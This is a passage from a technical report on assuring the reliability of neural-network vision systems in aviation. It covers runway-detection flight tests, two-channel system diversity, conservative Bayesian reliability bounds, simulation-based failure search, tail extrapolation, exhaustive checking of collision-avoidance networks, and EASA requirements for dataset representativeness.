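Their calculation for runway tracking has the same limitation. Before the network measures a runway, another network finds it in the image, and a tracker follows it between images. The tracker loses the runway after a set number of consecutive misses. If misses are independent and occur in 10% of images, the chance of losing the runway at least once in five minutes is 1.6% with a limit of five misses and 1.6 × 10⁻⁷ with a limit of ten. If each miss instead had a 90% chance of being followed by another, a tracker with a limit of ten would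 lose the runway about seven times in those five minutes.

Daedalean withheld the corresponding tracking analysis for its aircraft detector from the public version of the second CoDANN report for confidentiality, so outsiders can't check whether that analysis treats persistent errors differently.

### What happened in flight

Daedalean demonstrated the landing system to the FAA on 31 March 2021, using a Cessna 182 at airports in Florida. The study's summary reports 18 approaches, but its appendix plots 20. Only some of the runways appeared in the training data. On the first approach, the system began giving guidance 1.9 nautical miles from the runway and stayed within 0.3 degrees of the satellite-derived path for most of the descent. The satellite positions had an assumed uncertainty of 10 metres, so the comparison could not establish accuracy much finer than that.

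Most of the faults lasted for many images:

- During sharp turns, the system lost the runway for a few seconds. The prototype's computer could search for runways only once every 1.4 seconds.
- With parallel runways in view, it sometimes failed to settle on the right one and gave no guidance.
- On two approaches of the second flight, it tracked something outside the runway and gave wrong guidance. A monitor for unfamiliar inputs was not yet working, and the developers report that their later version recognizes the situation.
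- Between airports, it briefly tracked a river whose two bridges resembled the ends of a runway.
- An incorrect runway width in the database made it misjudge distance and altitude, although the approach angle remained correct.

Requiring several consecutive detections protects against random false alarms, which rarely occur in several images in a row. It does little to prevent the false detection of the river, which looked like a runway in one image after another. No generalization bound would have covered the database fault, because it was not a network error.

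The flights can't give a failure rate for normal service, because the pilots deliberately flew steep descents, sharp turns and approaches at dusk. Even 20 representative approaches without a failure would show only that fewer than about 14% of approaches fail, at 95% confidence.

### Uncertainty estimates and monitors

If the network's confidence values reliably showed which answers were likely to be wrong, the system could discard the worst ones. Cima and colleagues ask for calibration, which means that about 30% of answers given with 70% confidence should be wrong. They warn that modern networks are often badly calibrated, though developers can improve calibration by using a validation set to rescale the confidence values. Numerical outputs need their own checks, because the methods for predicting a range of likely values are theoretically sound only if training succeeds perfectly.

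Calibration is also an average. A well-calibrated network that gives a million answers with 99.99% confidence can still make 100 errors, and all of them could come from one approach. In the Daedalean study, several networks with different starting weights jointly estimated the uncertainty. Their estimate was generally too high, which is safer than too low. However, the errors were more biased on the validation set, mostly because of runways that had not appeared in training.

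Developers might also rely on a separate safety monitor to justify a lower assurance level for the network. Under ASTM F3269-17, an industry standard for unmanned aircraft, a simple monitor can switch control from a complex function to a trusted backup. Cima and colleagues reject this approach as a general solution, and EASA does not recognize the standard as an acceptable means of compliance.

They object that the backup may have no safe action to take. A taxiing aircraft can brake, for example, but stopping on an active runway may be more dangerous than continuing. The monitor may also need to interpret the scene as accurately as the network does, in which case developers might do better to spend that effort on the network's side of the system. Even a perfect monitor shows only that failures will be detected, not that the landing function will work.

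One proposal restricts the network to single images and leaves everything that depends on time to conventional software. The network, the filter and the monitor for unfamiliar inputs then share a high assurance level, and adding a safety monitor can't lower that level. The proposal leaves open whether future work could justify some credit for such a monitor.

### Why two channels do not multiply

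Engineers can also install a second channel that works differently, such as one that checks the aircraft's position by satellite and orders a go-around if the position is wrong. If either channel can make the aircraft safe, both have to fail for the system to fail. With a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻³ for each channel, the probability for the pair is 10⁻⁶ only if the channels fail independently.

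Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain why this is generally wrong. Experiments have shown that separately developed programs do not fail independently, because some situations are difficult for all of them. If θ_A and θ_B are the two channels' failure probabilities in a given situation, the probability that both fail is

P(both fail) = P_A × P_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

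where the covariance measures how far the same situations are difficult for both. Suppose 1% of approaches are difficult, and each channel fails on a tenth of those and on no others. Each has an overall failure probability of 10⁻³. Both fail on 1% of the difficult approaches, or 10⁻⁴ of all approaches, which is 100 times the product.

Three copies of a network share even more weaknesses. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft on the runway's centre line after touchdown. It has three cameras, each with its own network, and raises an alarm when all three answers disagree for ten consecutive cycles. If fog or worn paint misleads all three networks in the same way, they agree and the system raises no alarm.

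The study reports accuracy only as a mean squared error that combines sideways distance and heading. This error is 2.7 to 3.7 in daytime conditions and 15.7 at night. If distance is in metres, the daytime values guarantee only that the network's sideways error exceeds ten metres on at most about 4% of images. The true rate may be far lower, but the published average isn't enough to establish that.

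Littlewood and Rushby found a case where multiplication is justified. One channel, A, is complex and sometimes fails. The other, B, is so simple that it may be perfect, meaning that no fault in its design could ever cause the critical failure. Let P_B now be the probability that B is imperfect. Both channels can fail on an approach only if A fails and B is imperfect. Even if we pessimistically assume that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, the probability that both fail is at most P_A × P_B. The product is valid because B's imperfection is a fixed fact about its design, so knowing about it doesn't help predict whether a particular approach is difficult for A.

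A second neural network can't serve as B, since nobody expects it to be free of errors. The satellite check might, if its logic is simple enough for engineers to verify completely.

The assessor's doubts about the channels may still be connected. If A fails in testing because the developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) distinguish this problem from dependence between the failures themselves, which the product solves. Littlewood and Rushby allow for it with an extra term, C, for anything that could defeat both channels:

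P(system fails) ≤ C + P_A × P_B

A wrong entry in a runway database that both channels use would belong in C. They consider 10⁻⁷ plausible for C but suggest 10⁻⁵ as a cautious value, in line with a limit recommended for British nuclear plants. They think testing can provide credible evidence for values of P_A down to about 10⁻⁴ if the test cases are representative and the oracle is sound.

### The error rates that remain to be shown

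The table gives the network error rate that would meet a target of 10⁻⁵ per hour. The first five rows are for continuous use at ten images a second, and the last is for one approach per flight hour.

| What causes a failure | Further assumption | Permitted network error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Any single error | None | 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰ per image |
| Three successive errors | Errors are independent | 6.5 × 10⁻⁴ per image |
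| Three successive errors | Errors persist with probability 0.9 | 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ per image |
| Ten successive errors | Errors are independent | 0.11 per image |
| Ten successive errors | Errors persist with probability 0.9 | 7.2 × 10⁻¹⁰ per image |
| Network and simple check both fail | Check has a 1% chance of being imperfect, and C is 10⁻⁷ | 10⁻³ per approach |

Filtering makes the requirement easy to meet if errors are independent, but hardly changes it if they persist. The errors measured in Daedalean's system lasted for seconds, so a team should not rely on the figures that assume independence unless it shows that large errors fade much faster. It would do better to count the whole approaches on which the filtered guidance goes wrong, just as it would do better to count whole approaches as test samples.

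With a simple, independent check, the network's side of the system has to reach a failure rate of about 10⁻³ per approach. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence takes about 3,000 independent approaches without a failure, and demonstrating 10⁻⁴ takes about 30,000. An ambitious test programme could achieve either, but the margin also depends on C. At the cautious value of 10⁻⁵, C equals the whole allowance for a major failure condition. At 10⁻⁷, it equals the whole allowance for a hazardous one and is 100 times too large for a catastrophic one, even if the network rarely errs.

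## Ways to support lower failure rates than testing can show

After 10,000 independent approaches without a failure, a team can say at 95% confidence that at most about 3 in 10,000 approaches fail. Supporting a rate of 10⁻⁵ or 10⁻⁷ this way would take more approaches than the team can fly. Four methods are meant to support these lower rates, each using an assumption in place of the missing samples.

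| Method | What goes in | What comes out | What replaces the missing samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative Bayesian inference | A belief about the system before testing, and test results | An upper limit on the chance of failure at the next use | The prior belief is justified |
| Guided search in simulation | A simulator, and a model of how often each condition occurs | An estimated failure probability and a map of failures | The simulator and the model match reality |
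| Extrapolating the tail | The network's scores on randomly disturbed inputs | An estimate of how often a score becomes an error | The scores follow a normal distribution |
| Exhaustive checking | A finite table of correct answers | No errors on any entry | The table stands in well enough for every real situation |

### Conservative Bayesian inference

In Bayesian statistics, a prior is an assessor's starting belief about a quantity, here a system's failure rate. A complete prior gives a probability to every possible failure rate, which is more than most experts can honestly supply. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only one or two probabilities, and the calculation assumes the worst about everything else. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) sets out the method for systems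 that act on demand, such as a landing system that guides one approach at a time.

Suppose the assessor believes with probability θ that the system will never fail on any approach within the ODD, and says nothing about the remaining 1 − θ. The system then completes n independent approaches without a failure. A limit on the chance that it fails on the next one takes three steps:

1. Whatever its failure probability, a system passes such a test and then fails with a probability of at most about 1/(en), the limit of 0.37/n given earlier.
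2. Only an imperfect system can fail, so the chance of passing and then failing is at most (1 − θ)/(en).
3. A perfect system always passes, so the chance of passing is at least θ. Dividing the second figure by this one gives

Pr(failure on the next approach) ≤ (1 − θ) / (θen)

With θ = 0.9 and n = 10,000, the limit is 0.1 / (0.9 × 2.718 × 10,000), or about 4 × 10⁻⁶. An assessor who initially treated all failure probabilities as equally likely would get about 10⁻⁴ from the same test. The limit is based on the worst case, a system that fails about once in 10,000 approaches. Such a system fails often enough to matter but has a 37% chance of passing the test.

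The airline with 100 aircraft, each landing eight times a day, would complete 10,000 approaches in under two weeks. Supporting a failure rate of 10⁻⁷ would take about 410,000 approaches, or 17 months, and supporting 10⁻⁹ would take 41 million, or 140 years. To support 10⁻⁹ with only 10,000 approaches, the assessor would have to start out 99.997% sure that the system is perfect.

The prior has an even larger effect on claims about the whole life of a fleet. A perfect system never fails, so an assessor who starts with θ = 0.9 and sees no failures must assign at least a 90% chance to there never being one. Applying the limit of 4 × 10⁻⁶ separately to each of a million approaches would give only a 2% chance of completing them all without failure. Bishop and colleagues warn that the worst prior for one claim is generally not the worst for another, so each claim needs its own calculation.

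### Whether anyone can believe in a perfect image network

Bishop and colleagues contrast two beliefs an expert may hold about a system. One is that the system has a good chance of being entirely correct, because its function and design are simple and engineers have formally verified parts of it. The other is that the system is too complex to be correct but will very rarely fail. Bishop and colleagues expect experts to be more comfortable with the first belief than with putting a number on the second.

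The runway network fits only the second description. If it errs on 1% of its training images, it is certainly not perfect, so θ is zero and the formula gives no limit. The team could claim that the landing function as a whole is perfect because filtering and other checks compensate for every error the network makes. But in Daedalean's flights the errors lasted for seconds, and on two approaches the prototype gave wrong guidance. It is hard to see what evidence would make anyone 90% sure that a successor will never give wrong guidance on any runway in any permitted weather.

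In *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks*, Zhao, Banks and colleagues (2020) apply the method to systems that contain deep networks. They take partial prior knowledge from the system's development and verification, then update it with operating data. Development and verification are a sensible source for a prior, but for an image network they can usually support only a low failure rate.

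Littlewood and Rushby's product rule needs a prior of perfection for the simple check that runs beside the network, where such a prior is far more plausible than for the network itself. Bishop and colleagues describe a precedent for dividing the burden this way in the licensing of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain in the early 1990s. Experts couldn't agree that the evidence for the plant's software protection system supported a probability of failure on demand of 10⁻⁴. A review of the whole plant found that 10⁻³ would be enough, partly because a simpler hardware system could support a stronger claim. The regulators accepted 10⁻³ for the software on qualitative evidence, and extensive testing after licensing supported it.

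### Priors that assume only a low failure rate

If the assessor won't claim perfection, the starting point can be a statement such as "I am 99% sure that the failure probability is at most y". Before any testing, the worst case puts the other 1% on a system that always fails. With doubt x, the chance of failure is then at most

x + y − xy

which is almost the same sum as ε + δ for a test. The doubt usually dominates. To treat 10⁻³ as a safe figure, the assessor would need to be 99.91% sure of 10⁻⁴.

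Failure-free operation quickly reduces the doubt, because a system that always fails can't pass even one demand. The next table shows worst-case failure probabilities that Bishop and colleagues calculated for an assessor who is 99% sure of y = 5 × 10⁻⁴. The rows differ only in how much of that 99% the assessor assigns to perfection.

| Belief in perfection | Before testing | After 50 demands | After 1,000 demands |
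|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 5.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 10% | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 5.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 50% | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 3.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 90% | 1.0 × 10⁻² | 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.2 × 10⁻⁵ |

In the first row, the limit never falls below y, however long the test runs. The assessor said only that the failure probability is somewhere between zero and y, and the calculation places all of that belief at y. Testing can therefore turn 99% confidence in a claim into near certainty, but it can't support a stronger one. To support a claim of 10⁻⁵, the assessor would have to state before testing how likely the failure probability is to be below 10⁻⁵, and Bishop and colleagues note that experts are very poor at estimating such extremes.

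A failure during the test does much more damage. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, combined belief in perfection with evidence about failure probabilities. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, generalize the approach and explain that if the only prior belief is in perfection, one failure reduces the guaranteed chance of surviving future demands to zero, no matter how many successes the test also contained. This is because the failure rules out perfection, and no other stated belief excludes a system that fails almost every time.

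An assessor can avoid this by also stating how likely the failure probability is to fall within certain ranges. In one example, Salako and Muhammad assume a 90% probability that the system is perfect and put most of the remaining probability on failure probabilities below 10⁻⁵. If no failures occur, the guaranteed chance of surviving the next 10,000 demands approaches 100% as successes accumulate. After one failure, it can never exceed about 90%, or 0.005% if the assessor's highest stated limit is 10⁻³ instead of 10⁻⁵.

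Assuming less about the failure probability also makes the test longer. Under a uniform prior, which treats all failure probabilities as equally likely, 4,602 failure-free demands give a 99% chance of completing the next 46 without failure. Salako and Muhammad kept only three facts from that prior: the probabilities that the failure probability is below 10⁻⁶, between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁴, and above 10⁻⁴. In the worst case consistent with those facts, the same 99% chance required 46,861 failure-free demands. With one failure during the test, the two totals were 9,229 and 52,320.

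These calculations still assume independent demands. In *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), the assessor instead states how confident they are in independence and in each direction of correlation, and the calculation again takes the worst case. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) finds that a long enough run of successes can lower confidence in a failure limit, unless the assessor allows that the system may be perfect. An assessor would also see a long run without failures if the first demand succeeded and every later demand had the same outcome, in which case 10,000 successes give no more evidence than one.

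Even when a system may be perfect, doubt about whether test results are independent limits the confidence that testing can provide. If the assessor assigns a 90% probability to the system being perfect and a 5% probability to test results being positively correlated, worst-case confidence that the failure rate is below 10⁻⁴ levels off at about 95% as testing continues. The runway team can't rule out such correlation, even between separate approaches.

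### Guided search in simulation

A simulator can produce dangerous approaches without risk, but drawing them at random, as often as they occur in service, wastes most of the effort. Importance sampling draws difficult situations more often and corrects for this afterwards. Let p(x) be the probability of situation x in service and q(x) its probability in the test, and let f(x) be 1 if the network fails and 0 if it doesn't. The failure probability in service is then

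the average over the test of f(x) × p(x)/q(x)

For example, if low sun occurs on one approach in 10,000 but makes up half of the simulated approaches, each failure in low sun counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. The method requires the fewest simulated approaches when the test concentrates on situations where the network fails, but nobody knows at the start which situations those are.

Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues (2023), in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems*, look for them with a surrogate, a cheap statistical model of where the network fails. For every combination of conditions, it predicts whether the network will fail and how uncertain that prediction is. The surrogate is a Gaussian process, which assumes that similar conditions tend to give similar results. Each round of the search chooses three new points to simulate:

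1. the point where the surrogate is most uncertain
2. a point on the predicted boundary between success and failure
3. a random point from the predicted failure region, drawn in proportion to how often its conditions occur in service

The simulator renders these three situations, the network processes them, and the results update the surrogate. The first two choices initially favour conditions common in service, but this preference fades so that the search eventually reaches unusual ones. When the search ends, the surrogate replaces the network and predicts success or failure at each point of a fine grid. The failure probability is the share of the operating distribution that falls on predicted failures.

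Moss and colleagues first tried the method on three artificial problems with known answers. With 999 evaluations each, the estimates were within 1% of the true failure probabilities. All three kinds of point mattered. A search that uses only boundary points can follow one boundary and miss another failure region altogether. In a shorter trial with two separate failure regions, such a search had an average error of 94%, compared with 4% for a search that used all three kinds.

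They then tested a prototype runway detector on images from X-Plane, a commercial flight simulator. They varied the glide slope angle from 1 to 7 degrees and the distance to the runway from 0.1 to 4 nautical miles, and counted a missed runway as a failure. In their model of service conditions, angles were normally distributed around 3 degrees with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, and short distances were more likely. The detector missed the runway in 571 of the 999 images, whereas random sampling from the same model would have produced about six misses. The estimated failure probability was 5.8 × 10⁻³ per image, and the estimate settled after just over 400 images.

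This is an efficient way to find weaknesses, and Moss and colleagues report that it was being used to supplement the FAA certification of machine learning components for an autonomous cargo aircraft. As evidence for a very low failure rate, it is weaker than a test-set bound in one respect. The estimate for the runway detector has no δ, so there is no limit on the probability that the search missed a failure region between the points it tested. On the artificial problems, the surrogate agreed with the true system over 99.8% to 100% of the range of conditions. To support a failure rate of 10⁻⁵, the surrogate could be wrong about failures in at most 10⁻⁵ of the operating distribution.

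The estimate also depends heavily on the assumed frequencies, as Moss and colleagues stress. Suppose a network fails on every approach steeper than 5 degrees and on no others. Under their model of glide slopes, which has a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the failure probability is about 3 × 10⁻⁵. If the true standard deviation is 0.6 degrees, the probability is about 4 × 10⁻⁴, more than 13 times as high. A team with few records of steep approaches could easily make an error of that size. Moss and colleagues recommend learning the model from flight data.

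The model also has only two variables. The study suggests adding others, such as roll angle, weather, time of day and airport, but each new variable gives the surrogate more space to cover with the same number of points. The time needed to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of points.

Finally, the simulated images have to affect the network as real ones do. Moss and colleagues propose flying a representative selection of the safe situations and comparing the results with the simulator's. This would reveal large differences, but showing at 95% confidence that simulation and flight disagree on at most one image in 100,000 would take about 300,000 independent comparisons without a disagreement, which is as many flight samples as the simulation was meant to replace.

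### Extrapolating the tail

Another way to support a low failure probability is to measure how close the network comes to making errors. If the correct answer usually scores well above the alternatives, and this margin varies in a regular way, the team can calculate how often the margin would fall to zero, even if no errors have been observed.

*RoMA* (2021) introduced a method of this kind for classifiers, and *Bounding the Black Box* builds its certification proposal on it. The procedure starts from one input and a maximum size of disturbance:

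1. Generate many random variations of the input within that size.
2. Run the network on each and record the highest score that it gives to any wrong answer.
3. Check whether these scores follow a normal distribution, using the Anderson–Darling test. If they don't, apply a Box–Cox transformation, which stretches or compresses the scale, and check again.
4. Calculate from the fitted distribution how often the score would cross the threshold at which it counts as an error.

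Suppose the runway network decides whether a runway is visible, and the team makes 1,000 noisy copies of one image. The score for the wrong answer averages 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.08, and a score above 0.5 counts as an error. The threshold is five standard deviations above the average, so if the scores follow a normal distribution, the probability of an error is about 3 × 10⁻⁷. Counting errors in the 1,000 copies could not support a rate below about 3 × 10⁻³ at 95% confidence, even if there were none.

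The factor of 10,000 between these figures comes entirely from the normality assumption. No copy came near the threshold, so the data don't show what happens there. Suppose the network gives the wrong answer on one copy in 1,000, for instance because the noise joins two runway markings. There is a 37% chance that a sample of 1,000 contains no such copy. The scores could then pass the normality test even though the true error probability was more than 3,000 times the estimate.

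The original RoMA paper lists as limitations that the method depends on normality and gives no result when the transformation fails. *Bounding the Black Box* acknowledges that the normality assumption doesn't hold everywhere, for example when language models read text with random typing errors. The assessor can at least see when the method gives no result. The greater danger is a distribution that looks normal in the middle, where nearly all the samples are, but has a heavier tail.

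Katz, Levy and colleagues (2024), in *DEM*, define RoMA's result for a single input as the probability that a random input within a set distance of it receives the same label. They argue that a probability suits aviation better than a yes-or-no robustness test, because regulators accept failure conditions that are rare enough. To cover a whole category, gRoMA (global RoMA) samples inputs from it at random, runs RoMA on those the network classifies correctly, and averages the results. It then uses Hoeffding's inequality to bound how far this average is likely to be from the true average.

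That last step requires the large samples that extrapolation was meant to avoid. With 10,000 images and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's tolerance is 1.2 percentage points, however small the probability RoMA calculated for each image. A tolerance of 10⁻⁵ again needs 15 billion images. The average also excludes images the network got wrong before noise was added, so it measures resistance to noise, not the overall error rate.

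The main evidence for RoMA's accuracy comes from small ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks with 300 neurons each. For networks of this size, the Exact Count algorithm can calculate the true probability of an error by dividing the input space into smaller and smaller regions until the network is either right throughout each region or wrong throughout it. *Bounding the Black Box* reports that RoMA's estimates differed from the exact values by less than 1%. RoMA took under 16 minutes, while Exact Count took hours and failed to finish within 24 hours on slightly larger networks.

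If "1%" means one percentage point, the agreement is 1,000 times too coarse to confirm a probability of 10⁻⁵. A relative error of 1% would be much stronger evidence, but it would support extrapolation to 10⁻⁵ only if some of the exact values were about that small. In either case, the comparison covers networks with a few numerical inputs. It can't show that a camera network's scores remain normally distributed five standard deviations from the mean, where no exact method is available to check them.

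### Exhaustive checking

A stronger approach is possible for the collision avoidance networks because designers have already tabulated the correct advice for a finite grid of situations. Christensen and colleagues' Safety Net combines networks with a table of corrections, so it gives the correct advice at every grid point.

The study built Safety Nets for two simplified systems, one that advises turns and one that advises climbs and descents.

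| | Horizontal system | Vertical system |
|---|---|---|
| Number of networks | 40 | 9 |
| Grid points in all | 2.2 million | 36.5 million |
| Points where the networks are right, on average | 99.65% | 97.77% |
| Approximate number of stored corrections | 7,500 | 810,000 |
| Memory for the networks | 3.22 MiB | 1.44 MiB |
| Memory for the corrections | 1.54 MiB | 221.40 MiB |

Christensen and colleagues used the same data to train and to check the network because they wanted it to memorize that data, which would normally be a cause for concern. Safety didn't depend on having a good network, because the system stores a correction wherever the network disagrees with the table. A worse network needs more corrections and therefore more memory, but both versions fit in the 512 MB available on a current flight management computer.

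The real systems are much larger. For example, the simplified horizontal version fixes both aircraft at 200 feet per second, while the standards cover speeds up to 600 knots. Christensen and colleagues estimate that a full grid for the horizontal system would have about 1.2 billion points for each part of the problem, compared with about 54,000 in their version. At their measured 20 microseconds per answer, a computer could still check 1.2 billion points in about seven hours. Storing the corrections might be harder, because the networks would have to learn a far more complicated table.

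The guarantee covers only the grid points. If the 41 bearing angles in the horizontal grid are evenly spaced, they are nine degrees apart, and the system may round the direction of another aircraft by up to 4.5 degrees. At a range of 10,000 feet, that would shift the aircraft's assumed position sideways by almost 800 feet. The original table-based systems interpolate between neighbouring points, whereas a Safety Net uses the nearest one, so the two may give different advice between grid points even though they agree at every grid point. An engineer would have to show separately that the rounding is safe. The check also assumes that the table is correct, so a system that passes would reproduce any mistake in it.

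*Towards Certification of a Reduced Footprint ACAS-Xu System* (Damour, De Grancey and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier design that also combines networks with stored table entries, but covers the situations between the points as well. It divides the space of situations into boxes, and verification software tries to prove that the network's advice is consistent with the table everywhere inside each box. The first check uses DeepPoly, a fast program that calculates limits on the network's outputs for a whole range of inputs. Two slower and more exact solvers then check the boxes that DeepPoly can't resolve. If none of them can complete the proof, the system stores the table's answer for that box.

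According to Christensen and colleagues, the two best configurations agreed with the table on 95.4% and 95.8% of the space. The proofs cover every point in a verified box, so they are stronger than agreement on a grid, but they are much harder to obtain. The study verified 304,000 boxes for one pair of aircraft speeds and one time to closest approach. The networks took up 122 to 218 MB, far more than the later networks.

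Neither version can work for the runway network, because nobody can list every possible image with its correct runway corners. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 brightness levels, has about 10²⁴⁰⁸² possible forms, nearly all of them noise. Boxes don't help much, because a box around one photograph covers only small changes in the brightness of its pixels. An image of the same runway from slightly to the left, or in rain, has very different pixel values and falls outside the box.

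The team could instead make a grid of conditions, such as distance, angle and time of day, and render an image for each point in a simulator. The simulator calculates where the corners are, so every image comes with a correct answer. Even ten values for each of ten conditions would require 10 billion images. If a network passed on all of them, the team would still need to show that the images resemble those the camera takes in flight.

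## Showing that a dataset represents the operating conditions

Every bound so far assumes that the development data and the images the camera takes in service come from the same distribution. The runway team needs evidence for that assumption because it chooses its data but can't choose the airports and weather its customers will encounter. The work starts with the ODD, because developers need a written description of what the dataset should contain before they can tell what is missing.

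### From the ODD to data requirements

EASA separates the operational domain, which describes the conditions for the whole system, from the operational design domain (ODD) of the learned component. Under objective DA-03, applicants define the ODD's parameters and trace them back to the operational domain where they can. The ODD's ranges can be narrower, for example if the network works only in good visibility while the rest of the landing system can cope with fog. In exceptional cases they are wider, if extra data improve the network. The ODD also includes parameters that a pilot would not list, such as image contrast or blur from a vibrating camera. One parameter's range can depend on another parameter. In poor visibility, for example, the network might have to find the runway from two miles away instead of three.

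Applicants then turn the ODD into data quality requirements under objective DA-04. These cover the origin, accuracy, resolution and labelling of the data, protection against corruption, the independence of the three datasets, and completeness and representativeness. Experts review the parameters, their ranges and the links between them. EASA expects stricter requirements at higher assurance levels and might let a low-criticality project share some data between the training and test sets. Sharing data would undermine a test-set bound, which assumes that the test data were not used in training.

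How to write an ODD down is largely up to the applicant. Werner, Christensen and colleagues (2026), in *Formulating a Learning Assurance-Based Framework for AI-Based Systems in Aviation*, propose a table adapted from a standard for automated cars. Each row gives a parameter and its range, and marks it as included or excluded. For the learned component, they add the expected distribution and the sensor that supplies the data. Part of the runway network's table might look like this:

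| Parameter | Included range | Expected distribution | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach angle | 2.5 to 4 degrees | Normal, centred on 3 degrees | Satellite position |
| Visibility | Above 5 km | From airport weather records | Weather report |
| Sun's height | Above the horizon | From flight schedules | Date, time and position |
| Image blur | Up to two pixels | From test flights | Camera |

The distribution column matters most for a bound, because a range doesn't show how often each value occurs. Some parameters, such as the weather in an image, may not reach the network as measurements. Developers must still record them during data collection to be able to check them later.

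In this format, each included range applies in combination with all the others, so a team whose table includes both low sun and wet runways also commits to performance on wet runways in low sun. The team also assumes that any parameter missing from the table has no effect on the system, and Werner and colleagues require the team to validate that assumption.

Werner and colleagues tried the framework on a collision avoidance system and produced a more detailed ODD than earlier ODDs for the same use. Collision avoidance is a favourable case because a few numbers describe each situation.

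### What DM-07 asks for

Under Objective DM-07, applicants should verify their data "throughout the data management process" against the requirements they have set. EASA gives more detail in the anticipated means of compliance, where it treats completeness, representativeness and correctness separately. The MLEAP project used short, non-numerical definitions of completeness and representativeness, which EASA (2024) presented at a conference. A dataset is complete if it "sufficiently covers" the whole ODD, and representative if its key characteristics have a distribution similar to that of the real inputs.

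EASA describes representative data as sampled independently and "uniformly (according to the right distribution)" from the input space. Read literally, this combines two sampling designs. Uniform sampling gives every part of the ODD an equal chance of selection, while sampling from the operating distribution selects common conditions more often. The two are the same only if every condition is equally common in service.

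For a bound to apply, each condition has to appear in the dataset as often as it does in service, because E_out is an average over real operations. Covering conditions evenly helps with training, because a network can't learn to handle a rare condition such as low sun from a handful of examples. EASA's MLEAP report calls the trade-off between matching operations and covering conditions evenly necessary, because developers have to amplify rare cases for the network to model them correctly. Yet EASA wants the training, validation and test datasets all to be both complete and representative.

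### Reconciling the two designs with weights

Suppose 90% of approaches are in clear light, 9% in haze and 1% in low sun, and the team can run 9,000 independent test approaches. It could divide them among the three conditions (called strata in statistics) in the same proportions or equally. The table shows the upper limits on the error rate for each division if the network made no errors, with each limit calculated separately at 95% confidence.

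| Design | Clear | Haze | Low sun | Limit on overall error rate | Limit in low sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional | 8,100 | 810 | 90 | 0.03% | 3.3% |
| Even | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 | 0.09% | 0.1% |

The even design gives a looser overall limit because clear light makes up 90% of service but only a third of the test. In the worst case, all the undetected errors occur in clear light, and the overall limit is 0.9 × 0.1%, or 0.09%. However, the team learns far more about low sun with this design.

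If the network does make errors, the team has to weight them. Let w be each stratum's share of service and p its error rate. Then

E_out = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + w₃p₃

Suppose the even test produces 3 errors in clear light, 15 in haze and 150 in low sun, or 0.1%, 0.5% and 5%. The plain average is 168 errors in 9,000 approaches, or 1.9%. The weighted average is

0.9 × 0.1% + 0.09 × 0.5% + 0.01 × 5% = 0.185%

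which is ten times lower. In effect, each clear approach counts 2.7 times and each low-sun approach 0.03 times. This is the correction that importance sampling makes in simulation, applied to recorded flights.

The estimate is only as accurate as the weights. If low sun actually accounts for 4% of approaches and clear light for 87%, the error rate is 0.33%, almost twice the estimate. Testing more approaches would not fix this, because the mistake is in w, not in p. The confidence parameter δ doesn't account for this mistake either.

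Some weights are easy to measure. The date, time and runway direction give the sun's position, so the team can count low-sun approaches in flight records without any images. If 100 of 10,000 past flights landed in low sun, the share is between about 0.8% and 1.2%, at 95% confidence. But those records cover past customers, and an airline that flies evening services to west-facing runways will have a different share. A cautious team would therefore calculate its error rate with the least favourable weights it considers plausible.

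Weighting also can't correct for a stratum that has no data, or one whose data don't resemble the conditions in service. If all 3,000 low-sun approaches come from desert airports, the weighted average applies results for low sun over sand to low sun over snow.

### Counting points in cells

To check completeness, EASA suggests dividing each parameter's range into intervals, which splits the ODD into a grid of cells, and counting the data points in each cell. This works well for two or three parameters, but ten parameters with ten intervals each give 10 billion cells, as many as in the simulated grid of conditions. At ten images a second, a camera would need about 32 years to take one image per cell, even if no two images fell in the same cell.

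In practice, many cells would be empty. Ten parameters with ten intervals each give a grid of 10 billion cells. If the team drew 10 billion images evenly at random from the grid, about 37% of the cells would still be empty. Reducing the expected number of empty cells to one would take about 230 billion images. Using three intervals per parameter cuts the grid to 59,049 cells, but then a sun one degree above the horizon may share a cell with a sun at 20 degrees. Some cells describe impossible conditions, such as a midday sun on the horizon at the equator, and experts have to remove them before an empty cell can be treated as a gap in the dataset.

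A less demanding check considers only a few parameters at a time and looks for combinations with too few examples. If ten parameters are each divided into ten intervals, the 45 pairs of parameters give 4,500 combinations, and each image counts towards 45 of them. The MLEAP researchers ran this kind of search on recordings of air traffic control speech labelled with the speaker's gender, role and accent. According to EASA's MLEAP report, the scarcest pairs were women with Italian, Portuguese and Chinese accents. The search could not work on the project's photographs of aircraft damage, which came with too little information about the conditions.

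A cell can contain enough images but too little variety. For example, the cell for noon, clear air and a three-degree approach would have the same count whether its 500 images showed one airport or 500.

### Testing one parameter at a time

When the team knows how a parameter is distributed in service, it can test whether the dataset matches. EASA names several standard tests for parameters such as altitude, time of day or image brightness. The chi-square test compares the number of examples in each interval with the number expected. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test compares the share of the dataset below each value with the share expected in service, and takes the largest difference.

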